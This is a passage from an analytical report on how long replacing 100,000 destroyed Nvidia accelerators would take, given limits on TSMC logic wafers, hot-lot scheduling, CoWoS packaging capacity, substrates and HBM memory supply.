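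New 3 nm fabs would do little to speed up the replacement of a cluster destroyed now. TSMC plans to start volume production at one in Tainan in the first half of 2027, at another in Arizona by that autumn, and at two more, in Tainan and Japan, in 2028. Processors from wafers started in the spring of 2027 would be running in racks only late that year.

So 3 nm logic is in tighter supply than it was in 2025. This matters less than it seems for a single owner, because TSMC would need to move only one or two days of output from one customer to another. That output would most likely come from phones. Chiam and colleagues estimate that 5% of the 3 nm wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would make about 100,000 more Rubins, and they expect rising memory prices to reduce phone sales anyway. TSMC would have to reassign the wafers before starting production on them.

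The shortage matters more for the world's stock of accelerators. TSMC's 3 nm lines are full, so it can make more accelerators than planned only by using wafers meant for phones or other non-AI products, and only if enough memory and packaging are available.

### Hot lots

TSMC can also shorten the 14 weeks for some wafers by making them a hot lot, which goes to the front of the line at each machine. This shortens only the time spent waiting. As a rough rule, a hot lot takes between half and two-thirds of the normal time, which would reduce 14 weeks to between 7 and 9. Customers usually pay extra for this.

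Queueing theory shows who bears the cost. Take one machine that is busy a fraction u of the time and spends a fraction h of its time on hot lots. Let W be the average wait when every lot takes its turn. If hot lots go first but don't interrupt a job in progress, and all jobs take similar amounts of time, then

hot lot's wait = W × (1 − u) ÷ (1 − h)

ordinary lot's wait = W ÷ (1 − h)

For a machine that is busy 90% of the time, this gives:

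| Machine time spent on hot lots | Hot lot's wait | Ordinary lot's wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% shorter | 5% longer |
| 15% | 88% shorter | 18% longer |
| 30% | 86% shorter | 43% longer |
| 60% | 75% shorter | 150% longer |

When a foundry prioritizes only a few lots of wafers, known as hot lots, they finish much sooner and delay the ordinary lots only slightly. The delay grows as the share of hot lots rises. If every lot were hot, none would have priority over another, and the line would run as it did without hot lots.

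Rushing lots can also waste capacity, which gives real fabs another reason to keep the share of urgent lots small. For the most urgent lots, staff may hold a machine idle until the lot arrives, or run a furnace with one lot when it could take several. A fab with many such lots finishes fewer wafers overall.

The standard example's 6,300 wafers would fill about 250 lots. If TSMC started them all in one week, they would make up about 14% of that week's 5 nm starts, and ordinary wafers would wait almost a fifth longer while the hot lots passed through. Spreading the starts over four weeks would bring their share below 4%, but the last lots would start three weeks later and lose about half the time saved.

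For an owner who needs new wafers, hot lots would cut the time from blank wafer to running rack from 28 weeks to about 21–23. If the owner received 10% of Nvidia's output and the decision took two weeks, the total replacement time would fall from 40 weeks to 33–35. TSMC could also speed up wafers already in the fab, so one with seven weeks left might finish in four or five. Hot lots can't help with wafers that TSMC has already completed, and finishing a wafer sooner doesn't help if its memory or packaging slot isn't ready.

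The saving may also be smaller than this for Nvidia. If TSMC already gives Nvidia's wafers some priority, the normal schedule already includes part of the saving. Epoch AI mentions faster handling of AI chips at TSMC as a possible source of error in its timing estimates.

### Moving a design to another foundry

With TSMC full, lack of capacity wouldn't stop Nvidia from having the chips made at Samsung or Intel instead. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* puts the likely maximum output of Intel's newest production line at around 40,000 wafers a month, more than six times what the standard example needs.

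A chip design is specific to one manufacturing process, which makes it hard to move to another foundry. Engineers first describe what the chip should do in a form that is largely independent of the foundry. They then turn this description into a physical layout of billions of transistors and wires, following the foundry's rules on the minimum size and spacing of shapes. Another foundry has different rules, and its transistors switch at different speeds and leak different amounts of power. A layout that works at TSMC would break Samsung's rules in many places, and even where it didn't, signals would arrive at the wrong time.

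Nvidia would have to redo and recheck the chip's layout. It would also need new versions of the circuits that connect the die to its memory and to other chips. Designers either tune these circuits by hand for one process or buy them ready-made for it. The foundry would then make a new set of masks and the first test wafers. Nvidia would learn whether the chip worked only after the wafers had spent months in the fab, and a serious fault would mean changing masks and waiting again.

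Roughly, the redesign would take a year, masks and first wafers four to six months, and testing, corrections and early production another three to nine months. That adds up to between one and a half and a little over two years, not counting the time the foundry would need to reach good yields on a very large die. An owner would almost certainly get its chips sooner by waiting at the back of TSMC's queue.

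Moving a chip to a newer process at the same foundry takes much of the same work as moving it to another foundry. Nvidia can't relieve a shortage of 5 nm wafers by having TSMC make B300s on its 3 nm lines, and neither the B300 nor Rubin can use the 2 nm capacity that TSMC is adding.

A company can prepare by having its chip designed for two foundries. Tesla is developing its AI5 and AI6 chips at both Samsung and TSMC, which means paying for two physical designs, according to Chiam and colleagues. They also report that Samsung has entered Nvidia's data-center supply chain. Chen reported in July 2026, in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, that demand was already spilling over from TSMC to other foundries. But a second foundry can help with a replacement order only if its version of the chip exists before the accelerators are destroyed.

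Moving work between TSMC's own fabs is much easier. Borecraft reports that TSMC uses the same recipes and equipment at several sites, and Chiam and colleagues found that it was shifting some layers of 3 nm wafers to other fabs to free up capacity. If one fab is full, TSMC may therefore be able to start B300 wafers in another that runs the same process, without changing the design.

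## Advanced packaging

Finished logic dies are unusable until TSMC joins them to memory in a CoWoS package. An owner replacing 100,000 accelerators competes for that packaging mainly with other AI companies, not phone makers.

### From interposer to tested package

The name Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate describes the layers of the package from top to bottom. The chips are the logic dies and memory stacks. They sit on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that TSMC makes on a wafer. The interposer sits on the substrate, a small circuit board that connects the package to the server. The interposer is necessary because the wires on a circuit board are too coarse for the thousands of connections between a logic die and its memory.

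TSMC first makes several interposers on each wafer. Machines then place tested logic dies and memory stacks on each interposer and heat the wafer until tiny solder bumps join them. TSMC fills the gaps with a resin that hardens and protects the joints. It then cuts the wafer into separate units, solders each one to a substrate, and adds a metal frame or lid that keeps it flat. Test machines then run each package at high temperature to find weak ones.

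TSMC (2021) classes CoWoS as a "chip last" method because the interposer is made before the chips are placed on it. This lets TSMC reject a faulty interposer before placing any dies on it. Placement cannot begin until both the dies and the HBM are available, so a shortage of either leaves packaging machines idle.

The B300 uses a newer version of the process called CoWoS-L. The older version, CoWoS-S, uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer. TSMC's *CoWoS* page gives the interposer's maximum size as 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 mm². A reticle is the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. The B300's two logic dies cover about 1,600 mm², and its eight memory stacks cover about 970 mm² at the standard size Epoch AI assumes. With gaps and margins, the package is too big for CoWoS-S.

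In CoWoS-L, most of the interposer is a molded layer with copper wiring. TSMC embeds small silicon bridges in it only where two chips need very dense connections. It has mass-produced 3.5-reticle interposers this way since 2024. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found that the B200, which has the same layout as the B300, was Nvidia's first product with such bridges.

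CoWoS-L is harder to make because silicon, resin and copper expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp a large package and misalign its connections. Blackwell packages had low yields until a mask change fixed the problem in late 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### What a failed package wastes

Once the solder and resin have set, TSMC can't in practice remove the good parts from a bad package. One faulty joint can therefore waste two working logic dies and eight working memory stacks. Those parts cost about $5,300 at the prices used earlier, and memory makes up more than 80% of that. The packaging itself costs about $1,100.

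In May 2026, TSMC reported CoWoS yields above 98% (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*). That figure may cover only TSMC's own packaging steps and leave out packages that fail a later test, so the table compares it with 85%, the middle value used above to calculate logic wafers.

| For 100,000 working B300s | 85% yield | 98% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Packages to start | 117,600 | 102,000 |
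| Packages that fail | 17,600 | 2,000 |
| Logic dies lost | 35,300 | 4,100 |
| HBM stacks lost | 141,000 | 16,300 |

If the true yield is close to 98%, the standard example needs about 5,500 logic wafers instead of 6,300. It also needs 125,000 fewer memory stacks, which matters more because that many stacks are enough for more than 15,000 accelerators.

### CoWoS wafers needed for 100,000 accelerators

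The formula is similar to the one for logic wafers:

CoWoS wafers = units ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Epoch AI calculates the number of packages per wafer from the size of the interposer. TSMC's figures imply about 820 mm² per reticle, so a 3.5-reticle interposer covers about 2,900 mm². That is about 10% more than the combined area of the B300's dies and memory, which allows for gaps and margins. If the interposer is 54 mm square, 16 fit on a 300 mm wafer in a straight grid.

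These 16 squares cover only about 65% of the wafer, because large squares fit badly into a circle. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a growing limit on AI accelerators. TSMC is developing a version called CoPoS that uses rectangular panels, but it won't reach mass production before 2028.

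Morgan Stanley expects MediaTek to need 180,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, mainly for 3.6 million of Google's TPU v8t chips, according to *谁在抢CoWoS？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. That is about 20 chips per wafer. By this rough comparison, 16 per wafer is plausible for a large package like the B300.

The size of Rubin's package is less certain. 3DTested's *Nvidia's unannounced R100 AI GPUs reportedly coming in late 2025* gives an analyst's early figure of about 4 reticles, from before Nvidia had settled the design. Another figure in circulation is 5.5 reticles. TSMC's packaging vice president announced in August 2026 that the company was mass-producing packages that large, according to Li (2026) in *Chips*, but the largest packages may be for a customer other than Nvidia.

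Adding up the areas of the parts supports the smaller figure. SemiAnalysis describes Rubin as two reticle-size dies flanked by two input/output dies. If the input/output dies take up perhaps 300 mm² and the margin is the same as for the B300, the total with eight memory stacks is about 3,200 mm², or 4 reticles.

The disagreement matters less than it seems, because only whole packages count. A wafer holds 12 or 13 square packages with the area of 4 reticles, 12 at 5 reticles, but only 9 at 5.5. The table uses 12 and 9. Its last column assumes TSMC can package 130,000 wafers a month, a recent estimate for the end of 2026.

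| Replacement order | Packages per wafer | Wafers at 98% yield | Wafers at 85% yield | Share of one month's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 B300s | 16 | 6,400 | 7,400 | 5–6% |
| 28,600 Rubins, smaller package | 12 | 2,400 | 2,800 | 2% |
| 28,600 Rubins, larger package | 9 | 3,200 | 3,700 | 2–3% |
| 62,500 Rubins, smaller package | 12 | 5,300 | 6,100 | 4–5% |
| 62,500 Rubins, larger package | 9 | 7,100 | 8,200 | 5–6% |

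The standard example needs roughly 7,000 CoWoS wafers, which is less than two days of TSMC's output, or about two and a half days at the lowest capacity estimate of 90,000 wafers a month. Switching to Rubin saves a lot of packaging only if the owner's work can use 8-bit arithmetic. An owner who needs 62,500 Rubins may need as many CoWoS wafers for them as for the B300s.

Price is not an obstacle either. At Epoch AI's figure of $17,000 per CoWoS-L wafer, the packaging would cost about $120 million. In October 2026 TSMC was considering a price increase of up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, though TSMC had not confirmed it. The full 20% would add about $24 million to the cost of accelerators that sell for $4.3 billion.

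### How much capacity TSMC has

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so analysts estimate it from equipment orders and talks with suppliers. Epoch AI uses year-end figures from industry reports, but newer reports give higher figures for the end of 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives 120,000–140,000 wafers a month, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) cites market talk of 200,000 or more for 2027.

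| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 | 170,000–200,000 | 华尔街见闻 |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

These figures are not independent, because several analysts hear the same supply-chain rumors. TrendForce reports that in May 2026 TSMC forecast average CoWoS capacity growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. 华尔街见闻 puts the 2022 level at about 10,000 wafers a month. Five years of 80% growth would raise that to about 190,000 a month, which supports the analysts' forecasts for 2027.

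Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia took 58.5% of the capacity in 2025. By the end of that year, Nvidia had booked over half of TSMC's capacity for 2026 and 2027 (Chen and Chen, *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*). If Nvidia receives half of 130,000 wafers a month, or 65,000, the standard example needs about 11% of its monthly supply.

Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of packaging demand to fall in 2027 as AMD's rises (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). The bank puts Nvidia's demand at 780,000 wafers in 2026, or 56% of the total, and 1.2 million in 2027, or 45% (华尔街见闻). The lower share is compatible with Nvidia's reported bookings, because the bank's total also includes chips that other companies package. If TSMC's capacity grows steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month, it will package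 about 2 million wafers in 2027, and Nvidia's 1.2 million would be 60% of them.

The 2026 figure can also be used to check the estimate that Nvidia makes 150,000 accelerators a week. If 100,000 of the 780,000 wafers go to processors and network switches, the other 680,000 would be enough for 180,000 to 205,000 B300s a week. Actual output must be lower, because Rubin packages take more room and Nvidia doesn't get all the capacity it wants. The estimate therefore looks reasonable.

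### Why packaging became tight again

In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the company's CoWoS packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). The constraint had seemed to ease during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of that year, but only 83–86% in each later quarter.

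As with logic wafers, the remaining 16% at the end of 2025 was not all spare capacity. Epoch AI's estimate also combines all versions of CoWoS. Industry reports from mid-2025 described growing stocks of CoWoS-S packages while CoWoS-L remained in short supply. Idle CoWoS-S lines would have been of little use for replacing B300s, which use CoWoS-L.

Memory supply probably limited packaging as well. The four designers' share of the world's HBM reached 97% in the last quarter of 2025. If TSMC had packaging machines ready but too few memory stacks to put on the interposers, CoWoS use would have fallen even though customers wanted more accelerators.

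Demand then grew faster than capacity. Epoch AI's figures imply a total supply of about 640,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. Morgan Stanley forecasts demand for 1.38 million in 2026, more than twice as much. If TSMC's capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026, it could package about 1.2 million, or 87% of the forecast demand. This fits TrendForce's report of a shortfall of about 20% in June that would shrink to about 10% by the end of the year.

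Wafer counts also overstate growth in output when packages get larger. If production rises from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month while the number of packages per wafer falls from 16 to 12, package output grows by only 39%, not 86%. HardverFokusz's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) adds that bigger packages with more HBM slow down the machines and take longer to test.

Wei was answering a question about Intel's competing technology, so he had a reason to stress demand for CoWoS. But Chen also found CoWoS in short supply in September, and the possible price increase also suggests a shortage. The packaging shortage most likely eased in 2025, partly because memory was scarcer, and worsened again as larger chips and new customers arrived.

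Forecasts for advanced packaging supply in 2027 range from rough balance with demand to a severe shortage. UBS expects the industry's capacity to grow from 160,000 to 250,000 wafers a month during the year, according to 华尔街见闻. Steady growth between those levels would give 2.46 million wafers, close to UBS's demand forecast of 2.48 million. Another forecast in the same article predicts a shortfall of about 700,000 wafers. Morgan Stanley's demand forecast of 2.68 million exceeds the roughly 2 million wafers that TSMC alone could package by about the same amount. The outcome may therefore depend on how much other packaging companies can produce.

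### Ways to package more chips in an emergency

The quickest way to package an owner's chips is to use slots that TSMC has reserved for other customers. TSMC could also give those chips the same priority as hot lots, which might cut packaging and testing from eight weeks to five or six, though some tests take a fixed time. That cut would shorten the total from 26 weeks to 23 or 24 for an owner who starts with newly completed wafers and gets 10% of Nvidia's output.

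Outside packaging companies (OSATs) such as ASE and Amkor are also adding capacity. TrendForce expects another 50,000–60,000 wafers a month from them in 2026. The standard example would need about an eighth of that monthly capacity, so on paper they could package its accelerators in about four days.

The OSAT needs the right version of CoWoS. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up* named ASE's subsidiary SPIL as one of the few OSATs with a license and equipment for CoWoS-S, which can't be used to package a B300. According to 华尔街见闻, ASE's and Amkor's newer lines focus on CoWoS-L and the simpler CoWoS-R, which has no silicon bridges. AMD plans to use 270,000 wafers of non-TSMC capacity in 2027 for its Venice processors, about a third of what these companies could package that year.

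Nvidia would also have to approve the line. The OSAT would package a trial batch, and engineers would heat and cool the packages hundreds of times to see whether the joints hold. This might take three to six months. An OSAT that already makes B300 packages could skip the wait, and some may already make them. DIGITIMES's *TSMC's CoPoS equipment set for mid-2026; overseas suppliers shake up Taiwan firms* reported that TSMC's orders were spilling over to OSATs, partly because of Nvidia's requirements. In October 2026, TSMC appeared to be bringing in GlobalFoundries to help with CoWoS, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (2026).

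**Intel's EMIB** places small silicon bridges in the substrate, so it needs no interposer wafer. A newer version, EMIB-T, also carries power up through the bridges. 华尔街见闻 reports yields above 90% and an order from Google for its next TPU. That makes EMIB a real alternative for future chips, but it can't package existing B300 dies without a redesign.

To move an existing chip to EMIB, Nvidia would need a new substrate and probably a new bump layout, because the tiny solder bumps on a die have to line up with the bridges beneath it. Changing the bump layout could mean changing the top wiring layers of the die. Nvidia would then have to test the new package from the beginning. That would probably take a year or more. Nvidia's plans for Feynman, the generation after Rubin, wouldn't help an owner who loses a cluster now. 华尔街见闻 reports that Nvidia is considering EMIB for Feynman, although TrendForce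 expects it to use TSMC's CoPoS.

TSMC could order more packaging equipment, but in July 2026 Chen put delivery times at seven to nine months or more. October reports by Tom's Hardware and HardverFokusz gave up to eight months, while 华尔街见闻 gave more than a year for some bonding and inspection machines. The table uses seven to nine months plus a rough allowance for installation.

| Step | Weeks |
|---|---|
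| Delivery of the machines | 30–39 |
| Installation and trial runs | 8–12 |
| From the start of packaging to the first running rack | 12 |
| Total | 50–63 |

Machines ordered after the cluster was destroyed would take about a year to help, and would do so only if a finished cleanroom were available. A new packaging plant takes three years to reach full output, according to HardverFokusz.

TSMC told investors in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, because it works with equipment makers well in advance (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). It budgeted $60–64 billion for the year, with 10–20% for packaging, testing, masks and other items. But TSMC was describing machines it had already planned for, and an emergency order would add to those.

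TSMC's planned expansion is large compared with the loss. If TSMC goes from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month during 2027, it will add almost 6,000 wafers of monthly capacity each month. Five or six weeks of that growth would be enough to package 100,000 B300s a month. But other customers are already counting on the new capacity, so giving it to the owner of the destroyed accelerators would still divert it from them.

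### Substrates and glass cloth

Every package also needs a substrate, and a substrate designed for a B300 won't fit a Rubin. The substrate's core contains glass cloth, a woven fabric that strengthens it. Large packages need a grade of cloth that expands very little when heated, so that the substrate doesn't warp. Few companies make this grade, and the largest is Japan's Nitto Boseki.

Nvidia's November agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics suggest that it expects to need more substrates than its suppliers can now make. The agreements are weaker evidence that a lack of substrates is delaying packaging today. The standard example requires at most 118,000 substrates, which Nvidia would use in five to six days at 150,000 packages a week. Nvidia could probably supply these by reassigning substrates meant for other B300 orders.

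Restoring the world's stock of accelerators would take extra substrates and packaging capacity, but only a little at a time. Making an additional 2,000 B300s a week would require about 600 CoWoS wafers a month, or less than 0.5% of TSMC's capacity. TSMC could plausibly add that much by running its existing machines a little more efficiently. Each additional package would also need eight stacks of HBM.

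## High-bandwidth memory

Memory is the most expensive part of an accelerator. At the $15 per GB used earlier, a B300's eight HBM stacks cost about $4,300. Epoch AI estimates that HBM accounted for 60% of spending on AI chip components in 2025. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply almost all HBM.

### How memory makers build a stack

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of DRAM, the type of memory that PCs and servers use. The DRAM chips are stacked instead of placed side by side on a circuit board, and thousands of vertical wires run through the silicon, so the processor can read far more data per second than from ordinary DRAM.

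The memory maker builds the circuits on a wafer layer by layer, as TSMC does for logic. The maker etches narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form the vertical wires, called through-silicon vias. It grinds the back of the wafer until it is thinner than a human hair, which exposes the lower ends of the vias. It tests the chips, cuts the wafer, and bonds the working chips in a stack on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. It then tests the finished stack at high temperature and full speed.

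Memory makers can produce the base die for HBM3E, the type used in the B300, on their own DRAM lines. The base die for HBM4, the type used in Rubin, is more complex. Samsung makes its version on a 4 nm logic process, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. SK hynix gets its HBM4 base dies from TSMC.

Memory makers don't publish production times. A rough estimate is 16 weeks to make the wafer, including the vias, and six weeks for stacking and testing. That adds up to 22 weeks, with a plausible range of 16 to 26.

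That is longer than the 16 weeks TSMC needs to make and test a logic die, so the earlier figure of 28 weeks from blank wafer to running rack holds only if the memory is already in production. If both companies started from blank wafers on the same day, the logic dies would wait six weeks for the memory, and the first rack would run after 34 weeks. An owner who received 10% of Nvidia's output would have the full cluster after 46 weeks instead of 40. Hot lots at TSMC wouldn't shorten this.

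The chip designer also has to qualify each new type of stack by putting samples in its own packages and checking their speed, heat and error rates over long test runs. A stack that Nvidia hasn't yet qualified would be of little use in an emergency. *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속"* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung shipped its first samples of HBM4E, the successor to HBM4, in May 2026. Samsung plans to start mass production in the first half of 2027, 8 to 13 months later. Part of that time goes into preparing the production line, so qualification alone may be quicker.

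### Why taller stacks fail more often

A stack works only if every layer works. If each layer has the same chance of success, then

stack yield = (yield per layer)^(number of layers)

| Yield per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |

One bad bond near the top can waste the 11 good chips below it. Actual yields are somewhat higher than the formula predicts because designers include spare vias that can replace a few faulty ones.

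The makers keep their actual yields secret. SK hynix told investors in October 2026 that HBM4 yields were above plan and that HBM3E yields had exceeded the level it expected for a mature product, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. So further yield improvements would bring only modest gains for HBM3E.

### Memory needed for 100,000 accelerators

The standard example's 800,000 stacks hold 36 GB each, or 28.8 million GB in total.

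Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars, because the makers report revenue rather than gigabytes:

HBM cost = units × GB per unit × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

At $15 per GB and a packaging yield of 98%, the memory for the standard example costs about $440 million. Epoch AI puts the world market at $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, so the example would have used 3.9% of that quarter's supply. With a packaging yield of 85%, the share would be 4.5%. The price is uncertain too, and at $20 per GB the share would be about 5%.

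Prices have risen a lot since then, so the dollar figures for 2025 don't show how much memory the makers produce now, but Nvidia's output gives another estimate. At 150,000 packages a week and 288 GB each, Nvidia uses about 560 million GB a quarter. If Nvidia still uses 69% of the world's supply, as it did in 2025, the makers produce about 810 million GB a quarter. The standard example would then need 3.6% of a quarter's production, or 3–5% across the range of estimates for Nvidia's output.

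| Replacement order | Stacks | Memory | Share of a quarter's HBM | Share of the right type, if HBM3E and HBM4 are each half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 B300s | 800,000 | 28.8 million GB | 3.6% | 7% |
| 28,600 Rubins | 229,000 | 8.2 million GB | 1.0% | 2% |
| 62,500 Rubins | 500,000 | 18 million GB | 2.2% | 4% |

The memory needed is the largest of the three requirements relative to world output. It equals a little over three days of output (3.6% of a quarter), compared with about one day for the logic wafers and less than two for packaging.

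High-bandwidth memory also takes the most silicon. A wafer has room for about 500 memory chips measuring 11 by 11 mm, the footprint of a stack. If 85% of the chips, 89% of the stacks and 98% of the packages work, the standard example needs about 26,000 DRAM wafers, roughly four times the number of logic wafers.

### Who buys the world's HBM

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, up from about two-thirds in 2024, and that Nvidia's share rose from 46% to 69%. TrendForce put Nvidia's 2025 share at 68%, which supports the estimate, although analysts of this market rely on many of the same inputs.

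Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the market doubled. One cause was the increase in memory per chip, from 80 GB in an H100 to 288 GB in a B300. US export restrictions also cut Chinese purchases starting in December 2024, which left more HBM for American designers.

Nvidia already has most of the world's HBM on order, so an owner replacing Nvidia chips has to persuade Nvidia to use some of that memory for the replacements, but doesn't have to find a memory maker with stacks to sell. Getting extra HBM would be much harder if the chips came from a small designer with no large memory contracts.

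### What "sold out" means in late 2026

On October 28, 2026, SK hynix told investors that customers wanted more than double what it could supply and that its DRAM and HBM output was "effectively sold out" through 2029 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

The second statement combines signed contracts with orders that customers are still negotiating. Long-term contracts cover more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*, and the company plans to adjust its use of the rest as the market changes. HBM is more firmly committed than these totals suggest, because the company has already agreed on next year's volumes and prices with its main HBM customers.

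Samsung and Micron also separate what they have sold from what they are still discussing. The Micron entries come from 鲍 (2026), in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*.

| Maker | Agreed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 2027 HBM for main customers; 14 long-term contracts covering over half of 2027–28 capacity | The rest of its capacity through 2029, which customers are negotiating to buy |
| Samsung | All 2027 HBM; 10 long-term contracts | Contracts with 10 more customers; a goal of selling 60–70% of 2030 capacity in advance |
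| Micron | Most 2027 HBM and over 75% of total 2027 output; 26 long-term contracts | The remaining 2027 output; most talks now concern 2028 |

The signed contracts are hard to leave. Micron's contracts typically run for five years, and the customer must pay for a fixed volume even if it no longer wants it (*why did stock market tech selloff stop micron technology*, Fortune (2026)). By September, Micron's customers had backed their contracts with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. A memory maker could hardly take stacks from such a customer without the customer's consent. It has more freedom to redirect output still under negotiation, but most of that is for 2028 and later, too late for a cluster destroyed now.

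The makers had a reason to stress strong demand, because they were speaking to shareholders. The claim that requests are double the supply may also count some demand more than once, because a designer short of memory can ask all three makers for the same stacks. But the financial results point to a real shortage. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, which would be very hard to do if customers could easily buy elsewhere.

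"Sold out" means that every stack of HBM has a buyer before the maker produces it. A newcomer can't get memory, but existing customers still receive large and growing deliveries. In October 2025, SK hynix described its HBM as sold out since 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025), yet Nvidia's HBM purchases nearly tripled in 2025.

### Converting ordinary DRAM lines

Memory makers produce far more ordinary DRAM than HBM. HBM made up about 20% of SK hynix's DRAM shipments in late 2025, according to Asia Business Daily. The world's DRAM makers process very roughly two million wafers a month, and the standard example needs just over 1% of that.

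A chip already on an ordinary DRAM wafer can't become part of an HBM stack, because it has the wrong layout and no vias. The maker has to switch to HBM masks and start new wafers. It then needs spare machines for etching vias, grinding wafers and bonding chips, and ordinary DRAM lines have few of these.

The table compares possible sources of memory. It excludes decision time and assumes that logic dies and packaging are available. The last row assumes that stacking machines take as long to deliver and install as the packaging machines discussed earlier.

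| Source of the stacks | Weeks until packaging can start | Weeks until the first rack runs |
|---|---|---|
| Finished stacks that Nvidia already has | 0 | 12 |
| Unfinished stacks meant for other packages | up to 6 | 12–18 |
| New wafers on an HBM line | 22 | 34 |
| New wafers on a converted DRAM line, with spare stacking machines | 22–26 | 34–38 |
| The same, but with new stacking machines | 44–57 | 56–69 |

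New plants take even longer to add supply. In September 2025, Micron expected an HBM assembly and test plant under construction in Singapore to add supply from 2027 (*Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025). Micron's new wafer fabs should not contribute more meaningfully until 2028, according to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*.

Conversion would also create a shortage of ordinary DRAM. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, so making 28.8 million GB of it would displace about 86 million GB of ordinary DRAM. That is more than three times the server memory in the racks of the standard example, and the owner may already be waiting for that server memory.

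Ordinary DRAM has become so profitable that memory makers have less reason to convert lines to HBM. 鲍 reports that higher HBM prices for 2027 will narrow the gap between Micron's margins on HBM and on ordinary DRAM. SK hynix expects the same, which suggests that both companies have recently earned higher margins on ordinary DRAM. An owner could pay enough to make conversion worthwhile. Doubling the price of HBM for the standard example would add about $430 million, or 10% of the accelerators' $4.3 billion sale price. However, paying more can't shorten the 22 weeks by much.

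### Why HBM3E and HBM4 are not interchangeable

The speed of an accelerator's memory depends on how many data connections it has and how fast each one runs:

memory speed = stacks × connections per stack × speed per connection ÷ 8

A memory stack's bandwidth in bytes per second is its number of data connections times the bits per second each one carries, divided by 8. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 connections. At 8 gigabits per second each, the B300's eight stacks deliver about 8 TB/s. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 connections, and at about 9.4 gigabits per second each, Rubin's eight stacks deliver 19.2 TB/s.

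Each connection on a memory stack needs a matching circuit on the processor and a matching wire in the interposer. A B300 lacks the circuits and wires for the other 1,024 connections of an HBM4 stack. HBM3E and HBM4 also have solder bumps in different places and use different voltages and commands. Rubin's circuits are designed for HBM4, so an HBM3E stack wouldn't work there either. To switch types, Nvidia would have to redesign the processor die and the interposer, which would take longer than waiting for the right memory.

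The type of memory the owner needs therefore depends on which accelerator it chooses, and the supply of HBM3E, which the B300 uses, is shrinking. Nam reports that SK hynix expects to ship more HBM4 than HBM3E in the last quarter of 2026. HBM4 already accounted for about 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter. Micron began shipping HBM4 for Rubin in March, according to S&P Global (2026).

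This shift also indicates what Nvidia will sell next. Memory enters a package about eight weeks before the accelerator ships, so much of the HBM4 delivered this quarter will reach customers in early 2027. Rubin's output could then approach the B300's, although some of the HBM4 goes to AMD and others.

Memory makers can fall behind schedule, however. In July, SK hynix said shipments of some high-value products had moved to the second half of the year. 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*, interpret this as a delay to HBM4.

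### Shorter, older or slower stacks

A designer has more freedom when keeping the same type of memory. Nvidia could package B300 dies with memory stacks of eight chips instead of 12, which would give each accelerator 192 GB. The B200 has the same amount of memory and the same layout, so much of the testing is already done.

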